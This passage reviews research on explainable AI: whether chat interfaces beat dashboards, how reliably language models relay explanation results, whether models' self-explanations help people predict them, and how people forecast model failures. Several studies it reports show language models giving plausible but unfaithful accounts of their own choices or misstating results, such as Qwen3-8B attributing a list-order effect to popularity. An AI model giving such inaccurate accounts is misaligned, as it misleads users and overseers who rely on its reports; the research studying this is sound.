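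Mindlin and colleagues' report showed people every explanation at once. A dashboard lets people open one explanation at a time, so it offers much of the choice that their chat did. A loan experiment by He and colleagues compared a dashboard with a button-driven chat. Both offered the same five explanation methods, including SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a way to alter an application and see the new prediction. The chat did not improve understanding significantly over the dashboard. Together, the two experiments suggest that choosing what to see helps people, and that whether they choose from tabs or in a chat matters less. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments measured understanding in different ways.

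He and colleagues say in their abstract that the chat can bring about "a better understanding of the AI system", but they had preregistered this hypothesis and report in their results that they found no support for it. The abstract's claim rests on slightly higher self-ratings that were not statistically significant.

The researchers later added another group of 61 people, which was not part of the registered plan. These people could type any question to a GPT-4 agent, which chose an explanation method and put the result into words. They scored significantly worse on understanding of the features than people with the dashboard or the button-driven chats. This score reflects how well people's *own* reasons match the model's SHAP ranking. People with the agent requested SHAP explanations significantly more often than people with the button-driven chats, so a lack of these explanations does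 not explain their lower scores. GPT-4's wording may have obscured the ranking, or people may have understood it and preferred their own reasons. Asking them which features *the model* relied on would have distinguished these possibilities.

### When people also have to decide whether to follow the model

Participants in He and colleagues' experiment were asked to judge loan applicants rather than learn about a model. They first judged each of ten applicants without the model's help, then saw its prediction and could change their answer. One group saw only the prediction, and the others could also explore explanations. A second version of the button-driven chat encouraged people to check the features they had named as decisive.

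| Group | Kept their right answer when the model was wrong | Switched to the right answer when the model was right | Right final decisions | Average time for the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Button-driven chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chat about people's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 minutes |
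| GPT-4 agent | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 minutes |

The model misjudged three of the ten applicants. At these rates, someone who began with the right answer on all three would have kept, on average, 1.7 of those answers without explanations, 0.9 with the dashboard and 0.3 with the free-form agent. These averages are rough because each person's figure rests on at most three decisions, but the differences between the three groups were statistically significant. The button-driven chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard. Most of the drop in self-reliance therefore came with explanations in any format, and only the free-form agent clearly added to it. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people with explanations also accepted more of the model's right answers.

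He and colleagues attribute the overreliance to an illusion of explanatory depth, and suggest that fluent conversation amplifies it. They inferred this illusion from people's behaviour and did not measure it. They did not ask participants to explain the model and then rate their understanding again, or to estimate how well they could predict the model.

Some of the study's own results fit the idea that an illusion of understanding causes overreliance. People who said the explanations had helped them understand the influential features were less likely to keep a right answer when the model was wrong (a correlation of −0.29). But the correlation was nearly the same (−0.30) for people whose own reasons matched the model's SHAP ranking. If an illusion were the whole cause, one would expect overreliance to correlate more strongly with feeling informed than with sharing the model's reasons. People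 with the agent also relied on the model the most, yet they reported slightly less trust in it than people with the other explanation tools, though the difference in trust was not significant.

The agent's results could have more mundane explanations. The researchers had expected the study to take 30 minutes and paid £4, plus a few pence per right answer, but people with the agent needed more than an hour on average. Some may have grown tired and accepted whatever the model predicted. People also asked the agent for its opinion, with questions such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" If the agent repeated the model's prediction, they may have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

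### When the chatbot explains the model wrongly

People can learn from a conversation only if the answers are mostly true. Three raters checked a sample of answers from the image experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025). They judged about 83% of the trained chatbot's answers factually correct, compared with about 72% for the original LLaVA-1.5. People's choices improved even though roughly one in six of the trained chatbot's answers was wrong. One error the filter caught in the training conversations was the reply that Grad-CAM has no limitations, which could make someone more confident without teaching them anything.

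The raters in that study checked answers about machine learning in general as well as answers about the explanation on the screen. Feustel, Rach and colleagues looked specifically at how well a language model reports the results of explanation methods in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. They took 20 questions people had asked in real conversations about a credit model and a diabetes model. Each question already had a template answer, and a GPT-4-series model wrote an alternative from the same information. Nine experts and eleven lay people rated the answers for factual correctness on a scale from 1 to 5.

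| Kind of explanation | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Lay people: template | Lay people: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| All | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The experts rated the language model as significantly less correct on everything except background knowledge, which it only had to rephrase from a text. It did worst on SHAP scores. The designers had flipped the bar chart's axis to make it easier for people to read, and although the prompt explained this, the model sometimes interpreted the scores the usual way. It might then tell a loan applicant that her balance had helped her when it had counted against her.

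Lay people saw no significant difference in correctness for any kind of explanation. They failed to recognise that the stiff, technical templates were more accurate, but the averages suggest that fluent language may not have made the language model seem especially accurate to them. Both groups gave the language model almost the same overall rating (3.82 and 3.79) and disagreed mainly about the templates. Both groups generally preferred the language model's answers and found them more useful. The correctness ratings are not very reliable, however, because raters within each group hardly agreed with each other.

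A safer design withholds the results from the language model, so it cannot misreport them. In the heart-disease chat, the language model only chose which function to run and described what it was about to do. Ordinary code then ran the function and displayed the result in a template, much as in the Explanation Navigator.

The system could still run the wrong function. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 messages, and each got between 72% and 90% of its responses right in every detail. They report a best figure of 76.8% for TalkToModel's translation of questions into commands, though on different questions. When a message did not say which patient it was about, two of the models sometimes answered about patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. The user then gets a correct explanation of another patient's prediction, which is hard to notice. Most of the six were small or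 fast models, so the strongest current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

People can also misunderstand which system they are learning about. When asked to describe the model that predicted heart disease, one of the five participants named "gemini 3.1 flash lite", the language model behind the chat. The predictions actually came from a small decision tree. The dashboard had no second AI that people could confuse with the decision tree. Someone who confuses the two in a chat may judge the predictions by what they know about chatbots, and good answers in the chat could lead them to trust the decision tree without good reason.

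### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in who or what answered the questions, what the other group received and how the researchers tested understanding:

| Study | Who or what answered | Compared with | Test | Result of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Human expert | Reading one explanation | Choose the best classifier | Better |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Trained chatbot | Reading one explanation | Choose the best classifier | Better |
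| Mindlin and colleagues | Fixed questions and answers | Report with all the answers | Predict the model without help | Better |
| He and colleagues | Fixed questions and answers | Dashboard | Match between own reasons and the model's | No clear difference |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4 agent | Dashboard | Match between own reasons and the model's | Worse |
| Barbu and colleagues | Language model that picks functions | Dashboard | Find answers with the tool open | Too few people to tell |

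Conversation did best against the weakest alternatives. People who were given only a single explanation learned almost nothing more from reading it for 15 minutes, so almost any source of new information could have taught them more. A report with all the answers is a stronger alternative, but lay readers have to find the important parts without help. A dashboard already lets people look up what they want to know, and no experiment shows that a chat teaches them more than a good dashboard does.

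The explainer matters too. An expert can notice that someone has mistaken a heatmap for a temperature reading and correct them. A menu of fixed questions can't, because nobody wrote an answer for that misunderstanding. A language model can respond to it, but can also introduce errors. The human expert and the GPT-4 agent both held free-form conversations, but their results differed. People learned more from the expert than from reading, while people with the agent scored worse than people with the dashboard. The tests and tasks also differed, so these results can't be attributed to the explainer alone.

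Longer conversations don't necessarily teach people more. In the study by He and colleagues, participants using the button-driven chat spent 18 more minutes on the study than those using the dashboard, but showed no clear gain in understanding. A bank choosing between these tools for its loan officers would need to know how much they would learn from the dashboard if they spent those extra 18 minutes on it. Zhang and colleagues kept time equal in both of their experiments but not information, while the other researchers gave both groups the same information but did not keep time equal. None of these experiments controlled for both, so they can't isolate what the conversation itself contributes.

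The largest difference between the studies may be what participants were trying to do. In the study by Mindlin and colleagues, they had to predict what the model would do, and the best tenth earned a bonus, so they had a reason to study the explanations. In the study by He and colleagues, participants earned their bonus for judging applicants correctly, and the model's recommendation was already on the screen. They could use the chat to learn how the model worked or just to reassure themselves. The same conversation might therefore help a loan officer predict the model's behavior during training, but make the officer quicker to accept its mistakes later, when busy.

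## When a language model explains itself, can people predict it better?

In the conversations described so far, a chatbot explained a separate model. In a self-explanation, a language model explains its own answer. The reason it gives may be sensible, and even factually correct, without being what produced the answer.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and, in its written reasoning, attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was also first in the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Someone who had read the reasoning would have expected the order to make no difference.

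The same check works for the language model that rejected the loan applicant and gave her low savings as the reason. It is hard to look inside the model to see whether that is the real reason, but anyone with access to it can raise the savings figure, ask again and see whether the decision changes. A good explanation should help a reader predict whether it will.

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* was the first work to apply counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write in their own words. A model answers a question and explains its answer. Another language model writes related questions that the explanation seems relevant to. For each one, a person uses the explanation to infer what the first model will answer, or says that the explanation doesn't settle it. The first model then answers the new questions.

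In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find.

The test produces two scores. Simulation precision is the share of predictable questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer. Simulation generality measures how varied those questions are, and equals one minus their average similarity to each other.

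Deciding which questions are predictable was difficult. One model said that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought a reader could predict from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans. Others pointed out that it doesn't mention turtles or sharks. The researchers therefore told readers to predict an answer only if the explanation, together with common knowledge, logically implies one. Under that rule, a reader should probably not predict an answer to the turtle question.

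Here is how the scores would work with some invented results:

| Follow-up question | Reader's inference | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would a monkey outlive a dog? | Yes | Yes |
| Would a monkey outlive a cat? | Yes | No |
| Do humans usually live past 60? | Yes | Yes |
| Can turtles outlive sharks? | Can't tell | Not counted |

The reader is right on two of the three predictable questions, so precision is 67%. Generality depends on how similar the questions are to each other. One of the paper's similarity measures is the share of words that two questions have in common, leaving out words like "would" and "a". The dog and cat questions share two of their four distinct words, which gives 0.5, and neither shares any with the question about humans. The average over the three pairs is about 0.17, and subtracting that from 1 gives a generality of 0.83. If all three questions had asked whether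 a monkey would outlive some other animal, generality would have been 0.5.

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision averaged about 80% on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. Guessing would be right about half the time, and nobody made predictions without the explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. The test can at least detect bad explanations. When the researchers made models argue for the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

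They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent. Among explanations of the same question, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02), although the raters agreed moderately well (about 0.38). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the models more predictable. However, each precision score is based on only about six predictable questions, and such rough scores pull any correlation toward zero, so they could have missed a weak relationship, though probably not a strong one.

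### Twenty-eight people and two language models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison by testing people's predictions with and without the model's explanation. Their 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used language models often but knew little about explainable AI. In the first phase, they saw a yes-or-no question, the answer of a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, guessed the robot's answer to the follow-up and wrote a short justification. In the second phase, they did the same but could also see the robot's explanation of its first answer. Hong and Roth told them to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own opinion.

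The researchers started from 50 questions and made follow-ups in seven ways:

| How the follow-up was made | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changing the strength of a word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Changing an assumption with an "if" clause | 36% | 40% |
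| Free writing by three language models (average) | 53% | 53% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Accuracy rose by two percentage points after people saw the explanations, which could easily be chance with about 100 predictions for each kind of follow-up. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, more than a quarter of the scale's range. If people's confidence matched their accuracy before the explanations, it probably no longer did afterwards. The study had no group that went through both phases without explanations, so some of the added confidence may have come from practice or a second look.

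The claim in Hong and Roth's abstract that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and language models fits the results for language models much better than those for people. With explanations, accuracy rose by an average of 30 to 32 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, and 15 to 16 points for GPT-4.1, a stronger one.

These gains are not comparable with the human result, because the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to guess. On follow-ups written by GPT-4, with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation, the weaker judge attempted 57% of the questions without the explanation and 91% with it. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined, its score would have risen from about 69% to 85%,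 a gain of 16 points instead of 33. The same correction cuts the stronger judge's gain from 15 points to 7. That is still more than people gained on this kind of follow-up, where they went from 46% to 47%.

The volunteers' justifications suggest why the explanations did so little for them. Hong and Roth describe four kinds of case, without saying how common each was:

- **Helped.** The explanation stated a criterion that also decided the follow-up. One said that a national programme gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, from which a participant inferred that the robot would not think many students were *guaranteed* lunch.
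- **Redundant.** The follow-up was so close to the original that people already expected the same answer, and the explanation merely agreed with them.
- **Unresolved.** The follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't address. One participant noted that the explanation applied "if all conditions align", and could not tell what the robot would say once they didn't.
- **Misled.** The explanation contained a persuasive detail that did not determine the next answer. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous, and switched from a right prediction to a wrong one.

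Explanations helped the language-model judges more when GPT-4's original answer was wrong. In those cases, on follow-ups written by language models, judges who had seen an explanation repeated the wrong answer 20 to 30 points less often. An explanation may show that the answer was a slip the model won't repeat. The researchers measured this only for the language-model judges.

### Measuring the gain against what was possible

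A gain of ten points means more to a reader who started at 80% than to one who started at 50%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore reports the normalized gain:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

Other language models predicted Qwen 3 32B's answers with 71.18% accuracy without its explanations and 81.44% with them. They made 35.6% fewer errors when they had the explanations.

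The study covered 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign, based on a short list of facts. Five language models then predicted each model's answer about a similar case that differed in one or two facts. These similar cases came from real datasets, so they were more natural than edits invented by a language model. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with normalized gains between 11% and 37%.

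The normalized gain varied widely between tasks. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Across the tasks, in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation. The paper calls these explanations "highly misleading", though some of the predictors would presumably have been wrong without them too.

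Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a model to change its answer too often. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly expected a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% of the time with one. If people are more inclined to expect the same answer again, as many of Hong and Roth's volunteers were, there will be less of this error for explanations to correct.

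The normalized gain can also fall when a model becomes easier to predict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model to make its behavior match its explanations. After this training, even readers who had not seen the explanation predicted the model more accurately, with accuracy rising from 73.0% to 78.5%. That left less for the explanation to add, which lowered the normalized gain.

Predicting a model's answer is also different from knowing whether the answer is right. Explanations from the 18 models improved predictions by 12 points when the models' stated confidence was high, compared with 5 points when it was low. But the high-confidence answers were right less often than the others, 57% of the time compared with 68%.

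### Does a model know something special about itself?

If a model has access to its own reasons, its explanation should be more useful than one from another source. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation |
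|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations led to better predictions than another model's explanations did, and the differences were statistically reliable. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited how recently the person had joined, while Claude mainly cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. In a second case, the employee had more education and had been there longer, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors got the models' answers right when given each model's own explanation, and wrong when the explanations were swapped.

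Even so, an outsider's explanation provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit apparently came from explaining why someone might give that answer, which any capable model could have done. The remaining tenth is evidence of what the paper calls privileged self-knowledge, but a model could have such knowledge without inspecting its own workings. If a model tends to treat recent hiring as important, that tendency may affect both its decision and the reason it gives when asked.

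The outsiders in this test also knew nothing about how the other model usually behaved. To give outsiders that knowledge, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical records of how changes to a prompt had affected one of the two models, then asked both to predict the effect of further changes. For both models, the outsider's predictions were as good as the model's own. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier work with the same pair found an advantage for self-prediction in a narrower task, so the question isn't settled. The two results are compatible, though, because a model may describe itself better than an outsider unfamiliar with it would, but no better than one that has studied its behavior.

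### Unusual behaviour on open prompts

Karvonen and colleagues also tested self-explanations on much messier material, mostly real users' conversations with a chatbot. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, guessed at the causes, and tested each guess by editing the prompt and sampling new responses.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a computer program that contained a function for generating random numbers. The function takes two inputs named "max" and "min", picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max", and then adds "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, so "max" is not the maximum. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The misleading names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

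These investigations produced thousands of claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were hard to dismiss, because the agent had selected each one as promising enough to test. Five language models of varying strength judged whether such claims about two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, were true. They were given either the conversation alone or the conversation with the model's explanation of its own behaviour.

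The explanations didn't help any of the five readers. The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from the agent's investigations. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the trained models confidently named specific changes that would alter their behaviour, but were often wrong. Strong readers already predicted well from the conversation, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to turn a correct prediction into an incorrect one.

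### Reasoning, highlighted sentences and justifications

A reader could be shown other information instead of a self-explanation. In their later study, which used questions about short passages, Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. They found the attributions by altering parts of a passage and observing how the model's answer changed. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted how each of three small models would answer a different question about the same passage.

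| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exact matches, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written with the answer already given | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

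The fluent rewording was much less useful than the plain template sentence, which again suggests that how well an explanation reads is a poor sign of how much it helps. A bank that makes its model's explanations friendlier could lose information.

The large gain from step-by-step reasoning probably doesn't extend to every task. Most of it remained when GPT-5-mini used one model's reasoning to predict a different model, so the reasoning mainly conveyed information about the passage. On other tasks, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* found no clear difference between reasoning and justifications given after the answer, and neither did Hong and Roth in their study with volunteers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen models' short explanations for users were more helpful than their reasoning, which was about five times as long.

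### Why the results differ

| Task | Readers | Effect of self-explanations on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (*Do Models Explain Themselves?*) | People | About 80% precision, with no comparison |
| General knowledge (Hong and Roth) | People | +2 points |
| General knowledge (Hong and Roth) | Language models | +15 to +32 points, with refusals counted as errors |
| Cases described by a few facts (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*) | Language models | +4 to +11 points |
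| Questions about a passage (Hong and Roth) | Language model | +3 to +24 points, depending on the kind |
| Unusual behaviour on open prompts (Karvonen and colleagues) | Language models | None without special training |

The results differ most between cases described by a few facts and open prompts. If a model has only eight or ten facts about an employee, its explanation can include the important ones. The next case will change one or two facts from the same short list, so the explanation is likely to cover the change. In an open conversation, almost any detail might matter, including the order of a list or the name of an input. The model gives a sensible cause, but the edit often changes something the explanation left out.

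Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this difference in tasks may explain the conflict. They also deliberately chose unexpected behaviour. In ordinary cases, the sensible reason is often the right one, so a model that merely gives a sensible reason will seem to understand itself. Surprising behaviour removes that advantage. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how useful self-explanations usually are, but it is more relevant to someone who wants to know about a model's failures, many of which are also surprising.

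A loan application is closer to the employee records. If the bank's language model is given only an applicant's income, balance, age and a few other facts, its explanation may well help her predict its next decision. If it is also given her cover letter, its decision may depend on a phrase that neither she nor the model would mention in explaining it.

### Can language models stand in for human readers?

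Most of these results come from experiments in which language models read the explanations. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark that also uses a language model as the reader, calls human evaluation the gold standard but says it is expensive and slow. Thousands of predictions for each of 18 models would be hard to get from volunteers.

The best evidence for using language models in place of people comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, where GPT-4's judgments agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other. On general-knowledge questions, agreement was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 among people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the older GPT-3 and people was only 0.34. But these judgments were about what an explanation logically implies, made after detailed instructions and a qualifying exam. They don't show that an explanation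 would help people and language models equally.

Hong and Roth found that a language-model judge made the same yes-or-no predictions as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Random guesses would match about half the time.

There are good reasons to expect language-model readers to differ from human ones. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, argues that simulated readers cannot yet replace people, partly because cognitive biases affect people's decisions. A language model may also need the explanation less, since its own training can help it predict how such models tend to answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language-model readers can bypass explanations altogether.

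Testing explanations on language models instead of people could overstate or understate the benefit for people, and it is hard to say which. A language model can use every detail of a long explanation without getting tired, so it may gain more than a person would. But a strong model may predict so well without the explanation that it has little left to gain. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the two strongest predictors gained about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 to 12. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, trained explanations helped or did harm depending on the strength of the model reading them, and nobody knows which of those models a loan officer most resembles. The only study here that tested both people and language models found a much smaller gain for people.

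Substitute readers are still useful for discarding explanations with no helpful information before anyone pays for a study with people. But they can't reveal an illusion of understanding, and the experiments with language models had no equivalent of the volunteers' jump in confidence.

### One explanation is not a conversation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from readers who saw one answer and one explanation of it, and could not ask about any condition the explanation left out. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* proposed studying dialogue in future work, because people could use follow-up questions to find out what a model "knows". Hong and Roth list the lack of multi-turn dialogue as a limitation of their study.

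Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models can tell if a particular change would have altered their answer. In one test, users described a quarrel, gave their own opinion of who was at fault, and asked the model for its verdict. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have answered differently if the user had not given an opinion. In half of the cases, it would have. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B answered no every time, so neither model's replies helped identify which verdicts would have changed.

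After training on the results of thousands of edited prompts, the smaller model recognised 82% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered and raised a false alarm in 9% of the others. The larger one still recognised only 11%. Both are open models run without step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models may do better. But an applicant who asks the bank's language model whether $14,000 would have been enough may get a confident reply that is no better than a guess. It would be safer for the chat system to change the balance to $14,000, run the application again and show her the new decision.

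## Can people tell where a model will fail, and does dialogue help?

If a chat system reruns the loan application with $14,000 in the account, the applicant learns what the bank's model would decide, but not whether that decision would be correct. A loan officer who has to catch the model's mistakes needs to know both, because the model fails whenever its answer differs from the truth.

### Two predictions in one

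Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish between a model's decision boundary, which separates the applicants it accepts from those it rejects, and its error boundary, which separates those it judges correctly from those it misjudges. Someone can know the decision boundary well and still not know the error boundary.

Suppose the officer correctly predicts the model's decision for 80% of applicants and correctly predicts whether they would repay for 70%, with mistakes falling at random. The officer expects the model to fail whenever the two predictions disagree. This forecast is right when both predictions are right (56% of the time) or both are wrong (6%), for a total of 62%. If the model misjudges 30 of 100 applicants, the officer will foresee about 19 of those failures and raise about 27 false alarms.

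Now suppose an explanation lets the officer predict the model's outputs perfectly. The officer's forecasts of whether the model is right improve only to 70% accuracy, because the officer still misjudges 30% of the applicants. Always expecting the model to be right would be just as accurate, so overall accuracy is a misleading measure of how well someone can tell where a model will fail.

People find failures hard to predict even when they can watch them develop. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 students practised landing a spaceship in a video game. They then watched the first half to three quarters of recorded landings by an AI and by a human player, and predicted which would succeed. When they knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 65.9% of the human's failures but only 54.2% of the AI's, where guessing would give 50%. People tended to steady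 the ship above the landing pad, while the AI drifted outside it and then slid along the ground into place.

Kandul and colleagues also paid the students to estimate how many of their predictions were right. The students' estimates were about the same for the AI as for the human, so they hadn't noticed that they understood one less well than the other.

### Learning from the model's mistakes

An officer who sees how past decisions turned out can learn the error boundary without being able to judge applicants or predict the model. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which workers inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. The rule for defects was random, so workers couldn't judge the objects on their own. They could accept Marvin's advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that found the right answer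 but paid nothing. They learned the result after every round.

In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The worker played perfectly only in the second half, after working out that colour didn't matter.

Workers did better when a simple rule described Marvin's errors and when the objects had fewer features. They could also learn a rule that held only most of the time, as long as Marvin was always right about objects outside it. But when Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, workers barely improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in a typical round. The payments may partly explain this, because accepting Marvin's advice on an object outside the rule earned an average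 of 1 cent in that version (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers lost little by never learning when to trust it. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, which makes learning look easier than it was.

Most real models probably resemble the hardest version of the game, with errors that are common in some regions and scattered everywhere else. The loan officer also gets much worse feedback, because a default can take years to show up and nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

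Explanations could in principle replace some of this experience, but Bansal and colleagues point out that explaining how a system works may not show users when it will fail. They suggest explaining the error boundary itself. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) explores a similar idea, where developers tell users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases.

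### "Hard for me" and "hard for the model"

Without feedback, people often guess where a model will fail by judging how hard the task would be for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this in *Human Learning about AI*, using 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of them correctly and the average person 67%, and ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got it wrong. Yet the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's performance expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of a second group, who predicted another person's answers.

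Participants also drew the wrong lessons from ChatGPT's answers. They lowered their expectations more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and raised them more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. This reasoning makes sense for a human student, but it misled people about ChatGPT. ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and newer models' success may depend more closely on how hard humans find a problem. The experiment shows how people form expectations when they have little else to go on.

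In another experiment, the AI beat people on one set of problems (66% to 23%) and lost to them on an easier set (66% to 78%). Participants chose between a human and the AI 60 times, learning each time whether their choice had succeeded, and then assigned each set to the human or the AI. Half used a version of the AI that had a name, typed out its answers and was described in the active voice. The rest saw a plain "black box".

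| Final choice | Humanlike AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both sets | 34% | 15% |
| AI for the hard set, people for the easy set (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

This experiment included no explanations, and each group had fewer than 60 people. Still, a chat window has most of the features of the humanlike version. If these features encourage people to judge a model as they would a person, a conversational explanation could make the model's failures harder to predict, even when every answer in the chat is true.

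Other researchers have found similar habits. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's actual choices. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Generalising from one answer to another

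People who talk with a language model see a sample of its answers and may infer from them what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalisation function. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

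For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the two questions were usually related. For instance, a wrong answer in chemistry made people doubt the model on metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy didn't affect what they expected in arithmetic.

Sensible inferences about a model can still be wrong. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, answered an economics question correctly but got a line of arithmetic wrong. It also solved one puzzle about football players swapping positions but failed a nearly identical one. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right. Current models would rarely make these mistakes, but when a model fails less often, people also have fewer failures to learn from.

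Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations would match eight language models. If *b* is the probability a person gives that the model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The researchers average this over many questions and divide by the highest possible total. α is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. An α of 1 suits someone who would use the model if it were more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 suits someone who would need to be 99% sure.

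| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score when mistakes do little harm and the worst when they do a lot, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. This is plausible, because a model that gets most questions right leads people to expect success on the ones it gets wrong. But the difference between models is tiny. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt, on average, the answers that turn out to be wrong. GPT-4's score means people would give its wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with 61% for Alpaca. These expectations also came from a program trained to imitate the survey responses, not from people who had used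 the models. The high figure for all the models is more informative than the ranking, since it suggests that seeing one answer does little to warn people about the next mistake.

### Do explanations give failures away?

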